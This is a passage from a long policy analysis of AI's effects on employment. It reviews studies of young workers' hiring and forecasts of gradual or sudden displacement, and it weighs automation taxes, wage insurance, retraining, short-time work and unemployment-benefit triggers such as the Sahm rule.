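Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested whether remote work explains the gap by excluding occupations that people can do remotely, and the gap remained. The test is not decisive, because few highly exposed jobs are left after that exclusion. Timing can also help distinguish remote work from AI as the cause. Remote work spread in 2020 and 2021, whereas the gap opened in late 2022 and apparently kept widening as AI improved. If remote work were the main cause, the gap should stop growing once employers have settled on their working arrangements.

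Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology firms, which had hired heavily during the pandemic, cut back. Comparing workers within the same firm helps separate these effects from those of AI, but a firm short of money may still cut junior programmers before junior receptionists for reasons unrelated to AI. Researchers at Yale's Budget Lab, led by Martha Gimbel, found in 2025 that the US mix of occupations was changing only slightly faster than it had during the early years of the internet, and that the change had begun before the release of ChatGPT.

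### Why a Danish study found nothing

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that AI chatbots had no significant effect on Danish workers' earnings or recorded hours in any of 11 exposed occupations, and they could rule out average effects larger than 1%. They surveyed about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2023 and 2024 and linked the answers to official records of earnings and hours. Some employers encouraged their staff to use chatbots and others did not, so Humlum and Vestergaard could compare similar workers at both kinds of workplace, before and after the tools arrived. Workers reported saving about 3% of their time.

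This result is compatible with the American ones because the Danish study mostly follows people who already had jobs, whereas the American gap appears among people trying to get one. A bank can stop hiring graduates without changing the pay or hours of its existing staff. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found stable employment among experienced workers, so the results agree for the group both studies cover.

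Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish study compares workers whose employers encourage chatbot use with workers whose employers don't. If AI lowered demand for an entire occupation, both groups would suffer and the difference between them would be small, so this design is more likely to miss a real effect. The American design compares exposed with unexposed occupations. It would pick up that damage, but it would also pick up anything else that happened to those occupations, such as higher interest rates, so it is more likely to find an effect that AI didn't cause.

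The Danish data also end in 2024, before companies began using agents on a large scale. They are good evidence that chatbots alone changed little within two years, but much weaker evidence about the tools firms have bought since.

### Two readings of calm totals

The national figures show little disruption, perhaps because AI's effect on jobs is small, or perhaps because the effect is large but most of the displacement is still to come. Data from late 2026 can't settle this, because the Anthropic Institute's modest and extreme scenarios diverge mostly after 2027.

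Calm labour market data should do little to change anyone's mind about whether AI's effect on jobs is small or is large but just beginning. Suppose someone thinks the two equally likely. If the effect is small, the chance of 4% unemployment in late 2026 might be 95%. If a large effect is just beginning, it might be 80%, because most of the damage comes later. After seeing 4%, that person should put the probability of a small effect at 0.95/(0.95 + 0.80), or about 54%.

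The same observation would be much stronger evidence later, because calm figures are informative only once a large effect should already be visible. If calm at the end of 2029 had a 95% chance under a small effect and a 20% chance under a large one, the probability of a small effect would rise from 54% to about 85%. These percentages are made up, but any reasonable choice gives a similar pattern.

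The American findings on young workers are little better at showing whether larger cuts will follow. Employers who are going to shrink their office staff would probably start by not hiring beginners, but so would employers making a one-off adjustment, who need fewer juniors and then carry on as before.

### What would move first

Several measures should show which of the two readings is right before national unemployment does. The table's figures for AI's share of work, pay and unemployment come from the Anthropic Institute's scenarios. The modest scenario represents a small effect, and the substantial and extreme scenarios represent a large one. The lead times are rough.

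| Indicator | Lead over national unemployment | If the effect is small | If a large effect is beginning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring of young people in exposed jobs | Possibly several years | The gap stops widening | The gap widens and reaches people in their thirties |
| Share of all work that AI does | One to two years | About 2% at the start of 2028 | 4% to 7.5% at the start of 2028 |
| Pay in cognitive work relative to other work, compared with no AI | Perhaps a year | Less than 1% lower by 2030 | 6% to 34% lower by 2030 |
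| Unemployment among cognitive workers | Months | 2.9% in 2030 | 4.5% to 17.9% in 2030 |

Employers cut hiring first because they need layoffs only when they have to shrink faster than people leave. The low number of benefit claims therefore doesn't rule out substantial displacement.

Relative pay is useful because it would move even if unemployment barely did, as in the substantial scenario.

The average wage is a poor substitute for wages by occupation. It rose by 3% in the year to November, while prices rose by 3.8% in the year to October, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). Real pay is therefore falling, but inflation affects electricians as well as accountants. Only the difference between their wages could indicate an effect of AI, and other causes, such as a shortage of electricians to build data centres, would still have to be ruled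 out.

Firms' use of AI is an earlier signal than productivity because of the productivity J-curve, but only if surveys measure how much work AI does and not just whether a firm has tried it. About a quarter of US firms now use AI, but that would be true in all three scenarios.

A recession would make most of these signals harder to interpret. Higher interest rates, which the Federal Reserve uses to slow inflation, reduce hiring and lengthen job searches whether or not AI is involved. In early December, market prices implied an almost 97% chance of another increase, Infokava reports. The share of work that AI does should be less affected, though a recession might raise it if firms respond by automating more.

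### Leicht's two phases

Anton Leicht makes the second reading an explicit prediction in *AI & Jobs*. He argues that AI automation will look like earlier waves of automation at first and become a fundamental threat to human work only later. People who expect ordinary disruption and people who expect mass displacement may therefore both be right, at different times.

In the normal phase, AI is better or cheaper than people at some narrow kinds of work, such as programming. People still manage the systems and do the parts that AI can't. Cheaper work attracts more customers, so employment in a field can grow even as particular jobs disappear. Services that depend on people become relatively more expensive, which raises pay there, and new jobs appear around the technology. Some workers lose badly, but the economy absorbs them. Leicht expected this phase to begin within a year or two of writing.

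The normal phase ends when AI agents are autonomous enough to leave no tasks for people in the fields they work in. A software company, for example, would then consist entirely of agents, with no engineers directing them. The agents must also be general enough that displaced workers have too few other fields to move to. After that, people can keep jobs only by being cheaper than the agents at something. Leicht thinks this protection would weaken steadily, because agents keep getting cheaper while people can't live on ever lower wages.

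He suspects that perhaps five years will separate the two phases, and refers readers to other forecasts for better estimates. Training AI for vague, hard-to-check work is difficult and may be too expensive to be worthwhile, the physical world is an obstacle, and political opposition would slow the spread of firms run by agents. The length of the gap matters because, if firms adopt AI over those five years and its effects look ordinary throughout, partial automation could give governments no usable warning.

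### The credibility problem

During the normal phase of Leicht's sequence, employment is stable and the economy grows, so people who warned about mass displacement appear to have been wrong. Policymakers tend to listen to experts whose earlier predictions came true, so by the time deeper reforms are necessary, they may no longer listen to the people who proposed them.

In May 2025, Dario Amodei warned of 10–20% unemployment within one to five years. Nineteen months later, unemployment is 4%. The warning could still come true, since the five years end in May 2030, but anyone who remembers only the one-year figure will think it has already failed.

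Leicht advises people who worry about fundamental displacement to explain the sequence in advance and not to deny that normal automation will happen. He compares them with AI safety advocates who exaggerated the near-term danger of AI misuse and lost credibility when it didn't appear. The advice is sensible, but on its own it makes the prediction almost impossible to refute, because someone who has predicted calm at first can treat every calm year as confirmation.

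The remedy is to say beforehand what would show that the prediction was wrong, and by when. Leicht asks for such criteria but doesn't supply them, though his argument suggests several.

Suppose the normal phase began in 2026 and the second phase follows five years later. Agents should then be able to run whole businesses in software and a few other fields by about 2031. If they still needed people to manage them and do the difficult parts in 2033, the five-year estimate would be wrong, and the case for a distinct second phase would be much weaker. If agents could run those businesses but displaced workers kept finding similarly paid work in other fields, that would count against the account of what happens next.

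The prediction could also be too optimistic. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, within about two years AI displaces workers faster than the economy absorbs them, with hardly any normal phase first.

Re-employment would give an earlier test than either of these. Goldman's Pierfrancesco Mei found that workers displaced by AI are more likely than others to end up in a new industry, according to Mint. If those moves work out, they fit the normal phase. But if the share of displaced workers who find comparable pay within a year fell year after year while job openings held up, the labour market would be failing to absorb them, as Leicht's first phase requires it to.

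People who expect only a small effect should also say what evidence would count against their view. If AI did more than about 5% of all work by early 2028, or if the gap for young workers spread to people in their thirties, the modest scenario would be hard to defend. Forecasters can explain away data showing little disruption by citing a long diffusion lag just as easily as by citing a second phase.

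### Better measurement

Most of these tests need data that nobody collects well. The US survey of displaced workers, which asks people who lost their jobs what happened next, comes out only every two years. The latest was in 2026, so the next is due in 2028, and in the extreme scenario most of the displacement comes soon after that. The column in Mint proposes a larger and more frequent survey and a bigger budget for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, but says money alone won't fix low response rates.

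AI developers have the most direct evidence of how much work AI does. Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) supports requiring AI companies, including Anthropic, to report how customers use their systems and what happens to the workforce. It also calls for sustained funding for surveys about AI, focused on what researchers can observe directly, such as how intensively firms use AI and how productivity differs between heavy and light users. A small government unit would track AI's progress through each sector and flag early signs of trouble. The framework would use unemployment as the main trigger for policy, and suggests also watching labour force participation, underemployment, wages and the labour share.

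Anthropic publishes an index based on how people use Claude, but acknowledges that one company's data can't give the full picture. When Leicht wrote, the index left out business customers and programs that connect to Claude directly. He argued that it therefore underrepresented firms automating work, the use that matters most for displacement, in favour of people chatting with an assistant. He wants governments to compel AI companies to disclose more.

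Even complete usage records from every AI developer would leave gaps. A log can record that a system processed 10,000 insurance claims, but not whether the insurer laid anyone off, and developers can't see how firms use models they download and run on their own computers. Researchers would have to link usage to employment data. The Bureau of Labor Statistics already corrects its payroll estimates once a year against unemployment insurance tax records, which cover nearly all employees. If developers reported their large business customers' use of AI, the Bureau could in principle match it to those tax records and see whether heavy users were hiring less. Companies would object to revealing commercial secrets, and the matching would need legal protection for workers' data. But the results would not depend on employers' explanations for their layoffs, or on whether they answer surveys.

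## Policies for a gradual transition

If the displacement that Goldman Sachs expects were spread over ten years, it would affect 0.9% of US workers a year. Roughly 2% of workers retire each year, so in principle employers could make the whole reduction by not replacing retirees. Over two years, it would affect 4.5% a year, and retirements would cover less than half of it. In practice, retirements could cover less than these figures imply, because people don't retire from exactly the jobs that AI takes over.

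A slow transition also gives governments time to find out which policies work. In 2011 the US Department of Labor began a trial that randomly assigned tens of thousands of job seekers to different levels of help, some of which included money for training. Researchers published the main results in 2017. A ten-year transition is long enough for one such trial and a redesigned programme afterwards, but a two-year transition would be over before the first results came in. In a slow transition, Congress could also wait four to six years, for two or three rounds of the displaced-worker survey, before deciding whom to help.

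### The economic case for slowing automation

Economists are usually reluctant to recommend slowing a technology that raises output, because the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. Some make an exception for the transition, when displaced workers are stuck in shrinking occupations and governments can't easily find and compensate them.

In the model in *Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2024), the market failure is that workers cannot buy insurance against the automation of their jobs. Lehr and Restrepo estimate that US workers whose routine jobs were automated after 1985 moved to unaffected work at a rate of only 2.7% a year. Even with another 2% retiring each year, about half would still be in the affected jobs 15 years later.

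A tax on machines helps workers who compete with them, because the cost of the machine sets their wage. If software does an hour of clerical work for $20, no employer will pay a clerk more than $20. A 10% tax raises the price of the software to $22, and the clerk's wage with it. Paying displaced clerks directly would be better and would make the tax unnecessary, but officials struggle to tell whether a worker lost a job to a machine or for ordinary reasons. Trade Adjustment Assistance, the US programme for workers who lose jobs to imports, pays out less than one extra cent for each dollar of wages lost to import competition.

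The best tax on automating routine work starts at 7% to 16% in these calculations, depending on how well households can save, borrow and share risk. In the most cautious case, it falls from 7% to 2.5% over about 25 years. The tax falls because workers gradually leave the affected jobs, so raising wages there helps fewer people. If workers can save, the best policy blocks the technology completely for the first four to five years, which amounts to announcing it in advance so that people can build up savings and look for other work.

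Without the tax, displaced workers lose the equivalent of 1% to 3% of their consumption, while everyone else gains 8%. The tax turns the displaced workers' loss into a small gain and reduces everyone else's gain by one to two percentage points.

Lehr and Restrepo calculate that if machines had improved at half the speed, welfare would have been 0.42% lower, even with no tax in place. A modest tax prevents only the machine purchases that were barely worthwhile and raises money that the government can share out, whereas slower progress makes every machine worse and raises no money. Their argument therefore supports restraining firms' use of AI, but any case for restraining the laboratories has to rest on risks other than harm to workers.

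*Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) focuses on displaced workers' difficulty borrowing. Their income falls, then partly recovers once they have settled in a new occupation. They would like to borrow to get through the low-income years, but banks rarely lend to the unemployed against future wages.

Suppose delaying a machine saves a worker $1,000 in wages this year and costs the firm's owners $1,150 five years from now. At an interest rate of 2%, the owners' loss is worth about $1,040 today, so the firm doesn't delay. A worker who is behind on the rent might gladly repay $1,300 in five years for $1,000 now. Both sides would gain from a delay if she could make that promise, but nobody will lend to her on it. These figures are illustrative, but they show why firms that look only at the market interest rate automate too early. The argument holds even if the government doesn't care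 about inequality.

In a version of the model fitted to the United States since 1980, the best tax on automation starts at about 5%, rises to around 7% over a decade and reaches roughly zero in year 25. With this tax, automation takes 22 years to get halfway instead of 16. Workers in the automated occupations gain 0.80% in consumption, other workers lose 0.19%, and new generations lose 0.08%. The total gain is 0.20%, whereas Beraja and Zorzi estimated 4% in their 2022 working paper. Peer review did not change the direction of the result, but its size depends heavily on modelling choices.

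A government could give the affected workers the same benefit by topping up their wages, at a cost of about $19,000 each, or roughly $1.1 trillion in total with the workforce of 1980. Governments could also slow automation without a new tax. Beraja and Zorzi suggest temporarily cutting the subsidies many countries give for investment in machines, much as South Korea did, or charging firms more payroll tax after they lay people off to automate.

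*Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2022) bases its case for a robot tax on the fact that a tax office can see what people earn but not what they could earn, rather than on a market failure. Suppose the government tops up the pay of clerks on $40,000 a year. An engineer who makes twice as much an hour could work half the week, also earn $40,000 and collect the top-up, so the government has to keep it small. The paper counts as robots any equipment or software that replaces routine workers and helps the rest. Taxing robots raises the clerk's hourly pay and lowers the engineer's. The engineer would then earn less by working half the week, so the government can give clerks a larger top-up.

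In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, people choose an occupation once, when they start work. The best tax on robots is 5.1% for the decade from 2018, 2.2% for the next and 0.6% for the one after that. It then drops to zero, because the people who chose routine work before automation arrived have retired. Generous help for later generations would encourage them to train for disappearing jobs. The 2017 tax reform cut the equivalent US tax on such equipment from 3.8% to 1.8%, about three points below the model's rate for the first decade.

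| | Reason to intervene | Starting tax | Later path | Why it fades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lehr and Restrepo | Workers have no insurance and move slowly | 7% to 16% | 2.5% after about 25 years in the most cautious case | Workers leave the affected jobs |
| Beraja and Zorzi | Displaced workers can't borrow | About 5% | Peaks near 7%, then about zero by year 25 | Workers settle in new occupations |
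| Guerreiro and colleagues | Tax offices can't see who needs help | 5.1% | 2.2%, then 0.6%, then zero, by decade | Workers who can't switch retire |

The similar numbers are only somewhat reassuring, because two of the three calibrations use the same estimates of how US routine wages fell from the 1980s onwards, and all three describe a change that took decades.

A tax on AI would also be harder to apply than a tax on welding robots, because the same AI subscription can help one lawyer with research and replace another. Lehr and Restrepo's ideal rates differ even among routine jobs. In one case, they are 4.5% for software that replaces clerks and 6.1% for machines that replace production workers. A single rate on all AI would also tax the uses that help people do their jobs.

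Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo's case for taxing automation doesn't depend on how fast workers move to new jobs. Some automation is only slightly cheaper than the workers it replaces, so it eliminates jobs while adding very little to output.

### Adopting slowly in order to learn

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman argue in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* that uncertainty about a new technology's harms justifies adopting it slowly. In their model, the technology may turn out to do serious harm, for example through misuse, and some of the firms that have adopted it can't go back to their old methods. Each year without a disaster makes one look less likely, so the best path is to adopt slowly at first and faster later. If the possible harm grows in step with the technology's productivity, faster improvement calls for slower adoption, whereas firms would choose to adopt faster.

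That argument concerned misuse and applies only partly to job losses. Lost careers are hard to reverse, but the argument also depends on learning something from slow adoption, and the early stages of AI use reveal little about displacement. A government that slowed adoption for three years might end up knowing hardly more about the eventual job losses.

### If automation does not stop short of full

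All three tax results assume that displaced workers have better-paid work to move to, or that their children will. Without it, each argument changes.

The borrowing argument fails if machines will also take over the displaced worker's next occupation. Workers want to borrow only if they expect their incomes to recover. A worker who expects to be displaced again should be saving, so limits on borrowing don't constrain them.

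In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, the optimal robot tax is zero once machines do all routine work, because no routine workers are left whose wages it could raise. Some people still do other work, and the government supports the rest through ordinary taxes and transfers.

In Lehr and Restrepo's model, the tax raises wages as long as anyone works in a job that machines could do, and it fades only because people leave those jobs. If machines could do every job, the tax would have no natural end, and the economy would lose output every year to keep people in work that machines did more cheaply. Letting the machines work and sharing the proceeds would leave more for everyone, provided the government could collect them. *Optimal taxes and basic income during an episode of automation*, which models an economy where workers are the majority and set policy by voting, arrives at a permanent version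 of this policy, in which the government taxes capital more heavily than labour in the long run, whatever the technology, and pays workers the difference.

Governments can also start sharing the gains from AI while automation is partial, without slowing adoption. Jackson and Kanik propose taxing the people who build AI, whose wages it raises fastest, and paying the workers it competes with. If the aim is to keep displaced workers at their old level of consumption, the tax rate rises at first and then falls, because the economy grows faster than the cost of the payments. If the aim is to give them an equal share of the gains, the rate keeps rising. When a single company controls AI, its profits in the early years are too small to fund even the first aim, so a profit tax alone would fall short just when displacement begins. These taxes do no economic damage in the model because everyone works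 fixed hours, but real engineers can change how much they work.

A temporary tax best suits Korinek and Suh's bout of automation, where wages eventually recover and workers have good reason to borrow in the meantime but cannot. Beraja and Zorzi also found in numerical experiments that slowing automation brings larger gains when wages fall faster than they did in the US data. But the tax would have to be in force within the first year or two, before anyone could tell a bout of automation from the start of full automation.

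### Wage insurance

Governments already run programmes that help displaced workers without restricting automation. Wage insurance pays displaced workers part of the difference when they take a lower-paid job. The US version, part of Trade Adjustment Assistance, covered workers aged 50 and over who earned up to $50,000 in the new job. It paid half the lost wages for up to two years, up to a maximum of $10,000.

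Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive studied the programme by comparing workers just above and just below the age limit. Eligible workers earned more over the following years, mostly because they went back to work sooner. According to AI Frontiers, the programme raised the probability of employment by 8% to 17% and largely paid for itself, because people who work pay taxes and stop claiming benefits.

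An earlier Canadian trial, the Earnings Supplement Project, was less encouraging. In the mid-1990s, it offered randomly chosen displaced workers up to 75% of their lost earnings for two years if they found a full-time job within six months. The offer raised full-time employment by only about four percentage points and hardly reduced the time people spent on unemployment benefits. Many of the workers hoped to get their old jobs back or didn't expect to take a pay cut.

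The US payments are also small for office workers. A claims adjuster whose salary falls from $75,000 to $45,000 loses $30,000 a year. Wage insurance would pay half of that, so she would reach the $10,000 ceiling after eight months and recover a sixth of her losses over two years. Covering all 15 million displaced workers in Goldman's estimate up to the ceiling would cost at most $150 billion. That is $15 billion a year over ten years, or $75 billion a year over two.

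### Retraining

The trial that began in 2011 is the best test of ordinary US retraining. Job seekers who could get one-to-one help from staff, such as career counselling, earned more than those who could only use basic services. Adding access to training money did not raise earnings further in the 30 months of follow-up. That may be too short to show a benefit, because training takes people out of work for a while.

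Hyman followed workers in Trade Adjustment Assistance for longer. Some officials approved applications more readily than others, so some workers got help, including training, largely because of which official handled their case. They gave up about $10,000 of income while they trained, but after ten years they had earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers who didn't get help. By then the yearly gain had faded to nothing, perhaps because the new skills had also gone out of date, which AI could make happen faster.

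Programmes that train people for specific local jobs do better. Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed randomised trials of four such programmes and found earnings gains of 14% to 39% in the year after training. These programmes screen applicants carefully and work closely with employers. They mostly serve people on low wages, for whom a job in IT support is a big improvement. A 50-year-old programmer who took the same course would be training for a worse job than the one they had.

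The bigger difficulty is choosing what to teach. Coding courses were a standard recommendation ten years ago, and programming is now the field where AI has advanced furthest.

### Short-time work

Under short-time work, an employer cuts hours instead of staff and the government replaces part of the lost pay. Germany's scheme, Kurzarbeit, covered about 1.5 million workers at its peak in 2009. AI Frontiers notes that Germany was the only G7 country where unemployment did not rise in the financial crisis, and credits the scheme. But Michael Burda and Jennifer Hunt estimated that about 40% of the expected job losses that did not happen were avoided because employers had hired unusually few people in the preceding boom and so had fewer to lay off.

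Giulia Giupponi and Camille Landais found that Italy's short-time work scheme saved many jobs while firms were receiving the subsidy, but that the effect disappeared when the subsidy ended. The firms that used the scheme were often weak, and it kept workers from moving to better employers. In France, Pierre Cahuc, Francis Kramarz and Sandra Nevoux found that short-time work saved jobs at firms with severe revenue losses, while other firms collected money for workers they would have kept anyway.

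That record suggests short-time work is a poor response to AI automation itself, because it suits jobs that will return when demand recovers, and automated jobs won't. It could still help in a recession, when managers would otherwise make cuts they had been putting off. Those cuts would then be spread over later years, when displaced workers have a better chance of finding other work.

None of the three programmes helps graduates who can't get hired. Wage insurance and short-time work cover only people who have or had a job, and US evidence so far shows AI's effects mainly among people who never got one. An automation tax does help this group, because it makes hiring beginners more worthwhile.

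### Acting early or waiting

In 1962 Congress passed the Manpower Development and Training Act, largely out of fear that automation would leave skilled workers without jobs. Unemployment instead fell below 4% by 1966, and officials shifted the programme towards disadvantaged young people. The mistaken forecast did little harm because the money still trained people. A heavy tax on computers, passed out of the same fear, would have done far more harm.

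Wage insurance costs almost nothing if few people lose their jobs, so a government can set it up early without knowing how much displacement is coming. But a tax on automation slows useful investment from the start, even if no workers need protecting. Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* argues for targeted, adaptive measures over sweeping ones because the effects will be uneven.

Waiting also does harm, because help that arrives after layoffs can't undo much of the loss in workers' earnings. Steven Davis and Till von Wachter found that men who lost long-held jobs in mass layoffs went on to lose the equivalent of 1.4 years of earnings over the rest of their careers if national unemployment was below 6%, and 2.8 years if it was above 8%. For someone earning $65,000 a year, that is $91,000 or $182,000.

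Lehr and Restrepo also point out that a tax on automation does the least damage early on, when firms aren't yet spending much on automation. At the rates of job switching and retirement they use, more than a third of the workers have left the affected jobs after ten years, so a tax introduced then would come too late to help them.

Legislation takes time even in an emergency. The Great Depression began in 1929, but Congress didn't pass a national framework for unemployment insurance until 1935, and most states first paid benefits in 1938. Laws can also expire. Congress let Trade Adjustment Assistance lapse in July 2022, so the US wage insurance programme that had shown encouraging results no longer takes new workers.

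Gradual policies are vulnerable because they need several governments in a row to follow the same schedule. Colombia faced this problem when it opened its economy to imports in 1990. The government cut tariffs within two years because it feared that a slow reform would not convince firms to adapt and that a later government might stop it halfway. Lehr and Restrepo calculate that tariffs should still have been at a quarter of their old level after ten years, and that the faster reform would have been justified only if workers had changed industries at a rate of 20% a year, rather than the estimated 3%.

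Governments might never let a temporary automation tax end. Guerreiro and colleagues show that each later government would gain by abandoning the schedule for ending the tax and taxing robots again to help the routine workers of its own time. If young people expect that, fewer will train for other work, and the tax will create more of the routine workers it was meant to phase out.

### Preparing for a small problem before a large one

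People who expect a much larger disruption later, as Leicht does in his second phase, still have reasons to want these programmes. Helping the workers who will lose their jobs in the meantime is reason enough. AI Frontiers adds that near-term measures build the infrastructure for later ones. It recommends investing in labour-market data, simpler benefit systems and ways of paying people quickly, which many countries lacked when they tried to distribute relief during the pandemic. A system that can reach every displaced worker within a week could later be used to pay everyone.

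One objection to retraining, wage insurance and short-time work is that they use up political attention. A legislature passes few large economic laws in a decade, and a retraining act lets its members say they have dealt with AI. Disappointing results would then make voters more sceptical of the next proposal. Wage insurance and short-time work may also exclude most displaced workers after the all-tasks threshold, because they pay only people who find or keep a job.

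The objection is stronger for some policies than for others. Payment systems and better data are dull, fairly cheap and useful on any path, so they probably compete very little with larger reforms. The objection applies much more strongly to an automation tax. Employers would fight the tax, it might take years to pass, and in all three models it should be shrinking by the time machines could do most of the work.

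## Policies that must be in place before a sudden transition

If AI displaced millions of workers within two years, governments would have to pay them mostly through programmes and computer systems that already exist. A new benefit needs a law, software, staff and a way of checking who qualifies, and most of the layoffs could be over before these were in place. The United States had to build new benefits in 2020 while the pandemic was closing much of the economy.

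### Unemployment insurance in 2020

New claims for unemployment benefits rose from under 300,000 a week in mid-March 2020 to about six million by the end of the month. Congress responded quickly with the CARES Act, a relief law worth about $2 trillion, which Donald Trump signed on 27 March, two weeks after declaring a national emergency. In the recession that began in December 2007, Congress did not extend benefits until June 2008.

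During the 2020 pandemic, how quickly Americans got money depended on whether a system for paying them already existed. The IRS had bank details for most households and sent the first $1,200 payments in mid-April. States had never paid unemployment benefits to the self-employed, so they had to create new application forms and eligibility checks, and many took a month or longer to start. Many state computer systems also couldn't calculate benefits as a fixed share of each person's lost pay, so Congress added a flat $600 a week to everyone's benefit. Peter Ganong, Pascal Noel and Joseph Vavra estimated that about three quarters of eligible workers could collect more in benefits than they had earned at work. The Government Accountability Office later estimated fraud in pandemic unemployment benefits at $100–135 billion.

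Senator Ron Wyden said in 2024 that state unemployment insurance systems had "routinely struggled to keep up" (Senate Finance Committee, *Wyden, Crapo Release Framework of Unemployment Insurance Program Improvements*). Many still run on the same old software, according to Anthropic.

The pandemic is a poor guide to how many unemployment claims to expect. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, cognitive occupations lose roughly 10 million jobs in 2029, the worst year. Even if every lost job led to a claim, that would add about 190,000 claims a week, roughly doubling today's number. State offices handled more than 600,000 a week in early 2009.

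How long people stay unemployed would be the harder problem. About 18 million of the 23 million people unemployed in April 2020 were on temporary layoff and expected to return to their jobs. In the extreme scenario, about 20 million people are unemployed at the start of 2030, and few of them could expect their old jobs back. Regular unemployment benefits last at most 26 weeks in nearly every state, and most jobless workers don't qualify for them, according to the National Employment Law Project, an advocacy group. Equitable Growth's *What happens to U.S. workers without access to Unemployment Insurance* predicts that the rules will exclude millions of the people AI may affect.

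Congress had also set the $600 supplement to expire in July 2020. Unemployment was still 10.2% that month, and Congress took five months to agree on a $300 replacement. If the supplement had been tied to the unemployment rate, workers would have kept receiving it.

### How a trigger works

A trigger is a rule, fixed in advance, that starts a policy when an indicator crosses a set value. Legislators have to choose the indicator, the value, how long the indicator must stay past that value, which policy starts, and what ends it.

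The US Extended Benefits programme, which dates from 1970, lengthens unemployment benefits under a preset rule. States can choose a trigger based on their unemployment rate averaged over three months. The average must reach 6.5% and be at least 10% higher than in the same months of one of the previous two years. People who have used up their regular benefits then get up to 13 more weeks, or up to 20 if the rate is 8% or more. The programme stays on for at least 13 weeks and stops after that if either condition fails.

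This design assumes that unemployment rises and then falls. Suppose AI pushes a state's rate from 5% to 9% and it stays there. After a little over two years, 9% is no longer higher than the rate in either of the two previous years, so the extra benefits stop even though unemployment hasn't fallen. Congress faced this problem after the 2008 crisis and temporarily let states compare with a third year.

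States that don't choose the option use a worse indicator, the share of covered workers drawing regular benefits. That share falls when people run out of benefits, so it can improve while the labour market gets worse. Anthropic favours a single automatic trigger for all states.

### The Sahm rule in the substantial scenario

In 2019, the economist Claudia Sahm designed the best-known trigger to start automatic payments to households early in a recession. It takes effect when the three-month average of the national unemployment rate is at least 0.5 percentage points above its lowest value in the previous 12 months. If the lowest average was 3.8%, it takes effect at 4.3%.

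In the substantial scenario, unemployment rises from 3.8% in mid-2026 to 4.6% at the start of 2030. Korinek and colleagues give exact rates only for 2030, so the timing of the rise has to be assumed. If the added unemployment grows in step with AI's share of all work, 0.37 points of the rise (46%) come in 2029. If it instead tracks the speed at which AI takes over work, the rise in 2029 is about 0.25 points. Neither increase would trigger the Sahm rule.

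Meanwhile, cognitive occupations lose 3.9% of their jobs, relative to the labour force, and their pay falls about 6% behind pay in other work. Unemployment among cognitive workers rises from 2.9% to 4.5%. A Sahm rule applied only to these workers would be triggered early in 2029 under the first assumption. Under the second, it would reach 0.48 at the end of 2029, just below the 0.5 threshold.

The same method gives rough dates for other triggers, including the 8.5% in a bill Wyden introduced in October 2026 and the 10% in Anthropic's framework.

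| Trigger | Substantial scenario, to 2030 | Extreme scenario, to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Sahm rule, all workers | Never fires | Fires by about the start of 2028 |
| Sahm rule, cognitive workers | Fires in 2029 or narrowly misses | Fires in 2027 |
| Unemployment reaches 8.5% | Never fires | Fires in 2029 |
| Unemployment reaches 10% | Never fires | Fires in 2029 |

The Sahm rule gives about two years' notice of mass unemployment in the extreme scenario. A trigger at 8.5% or 10% unemployment fires after most of the displacement has already happened, which is soon enough to extend benefits but far too late to start designing a new tax.

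### Triggers by occupation

A trigger for cognitive workers could extend benefits for those who had lost cognitive jobs. Another 26 weeks at $450 a week for a million people would cost about $12 billion.

Narrower groups are harder to measure. The monthly household survey behind the unemployment rate covers roughly 50,000 people in the labour force, so an occupation with 1% of all workers has about 500 respondents. Five more of them out of work would raise the occupation's unemployment rate by a percentage point, so a half-point trigger would fire by chance. Benefit records cover far more people, but they miss anyone who doesn't claim. Both sources would also miss graduates who can't get a first job, since they have no previous occupation.

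The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* argues against targeting help at particular groups of workers. A government that had subsidised radiologists when people expected AI to replace them would have wasted the money. It could just as easily help beginners and then discover that mid-career workers were in more trouble. The article recommends general programmes such as unemployment insurance, which pay whoever turns out to need them. This argument is persuasive for benefits, but a general programme with a national trigger does nothing extra for anyone in the substantial scenario, so it still needs either a more sensitive trigger or better benefits at all times.

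### False alarms, gaming and proof of cause

The Sahm rule fired in July 2024 without a recession, largely because immigration had enlarged the labour force faster than employers could hire. Sahm proposed that the rule trigger payments of 0.7% of GDP, and at that size the false alarm would have cost about $200 billion. Extending unemployment benefits would have cost far less because few people were out of work. A policy that pays only people who have lost their jobs can therefore have a much more sensitive trigger.

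Ordinary recessions would also set off any unemployment trigger. That is fine for temporary income support, which people need whatever the cause, but it is a serious problem for permanent changes such as a new tax system. Adding a growth condition would help, because output normally falls in a recession but rises fast in the Anthropic Institute's scenarios. For example, a rule might require unemployment to rise by two percentage points over a period when the economy grew by at least 3% a year.

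A rule that uses fast economic growth and unemployment to detect AI displacement should require unemployment to be rising, not just high. In 1984 the US economy grew by 7.2% with average unemployment of 7.5%, but that was a recovery and unemployment was falling. The rule would still miss AI displacement during a recession, so income support shouldn't depend on it.

A national household survey is hard to manipulate. State benefit data are easier to influence, because a state lowers its own indicator when it pays benefits for fewer weeks or rejects more claims. Triggers based on occupation would give employers and workers a reason to change job titles.

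A requirement to prove that AI caused a layoff would also be hard to meet. Under Trade Adjustment Assistance, the Labor Department had to certify that imports had contributed to the layoffs. Customs records track imports, but there are no similar records for AI, and employers' own explanations for layoffs are unreliable. A bipartisan pair of senators wants better data on AI's effects at work, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026), but better national data wouldn't settle individual claims.

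Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) describes a plan by Suchet Mittal and Sam Manning for an AI version of that programme, starting at about $700 million a year and growing with displacement. On Goldman Sachs's ten-year path, the starting budget would come to about $470 for each displaced worker. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* would instead strengthen support for people who lose a job "for any reason". Covering everyone who loses a job costs more, but people get the money without a dispute over whether AI caused the loss.

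### Taxes that depend less on wages

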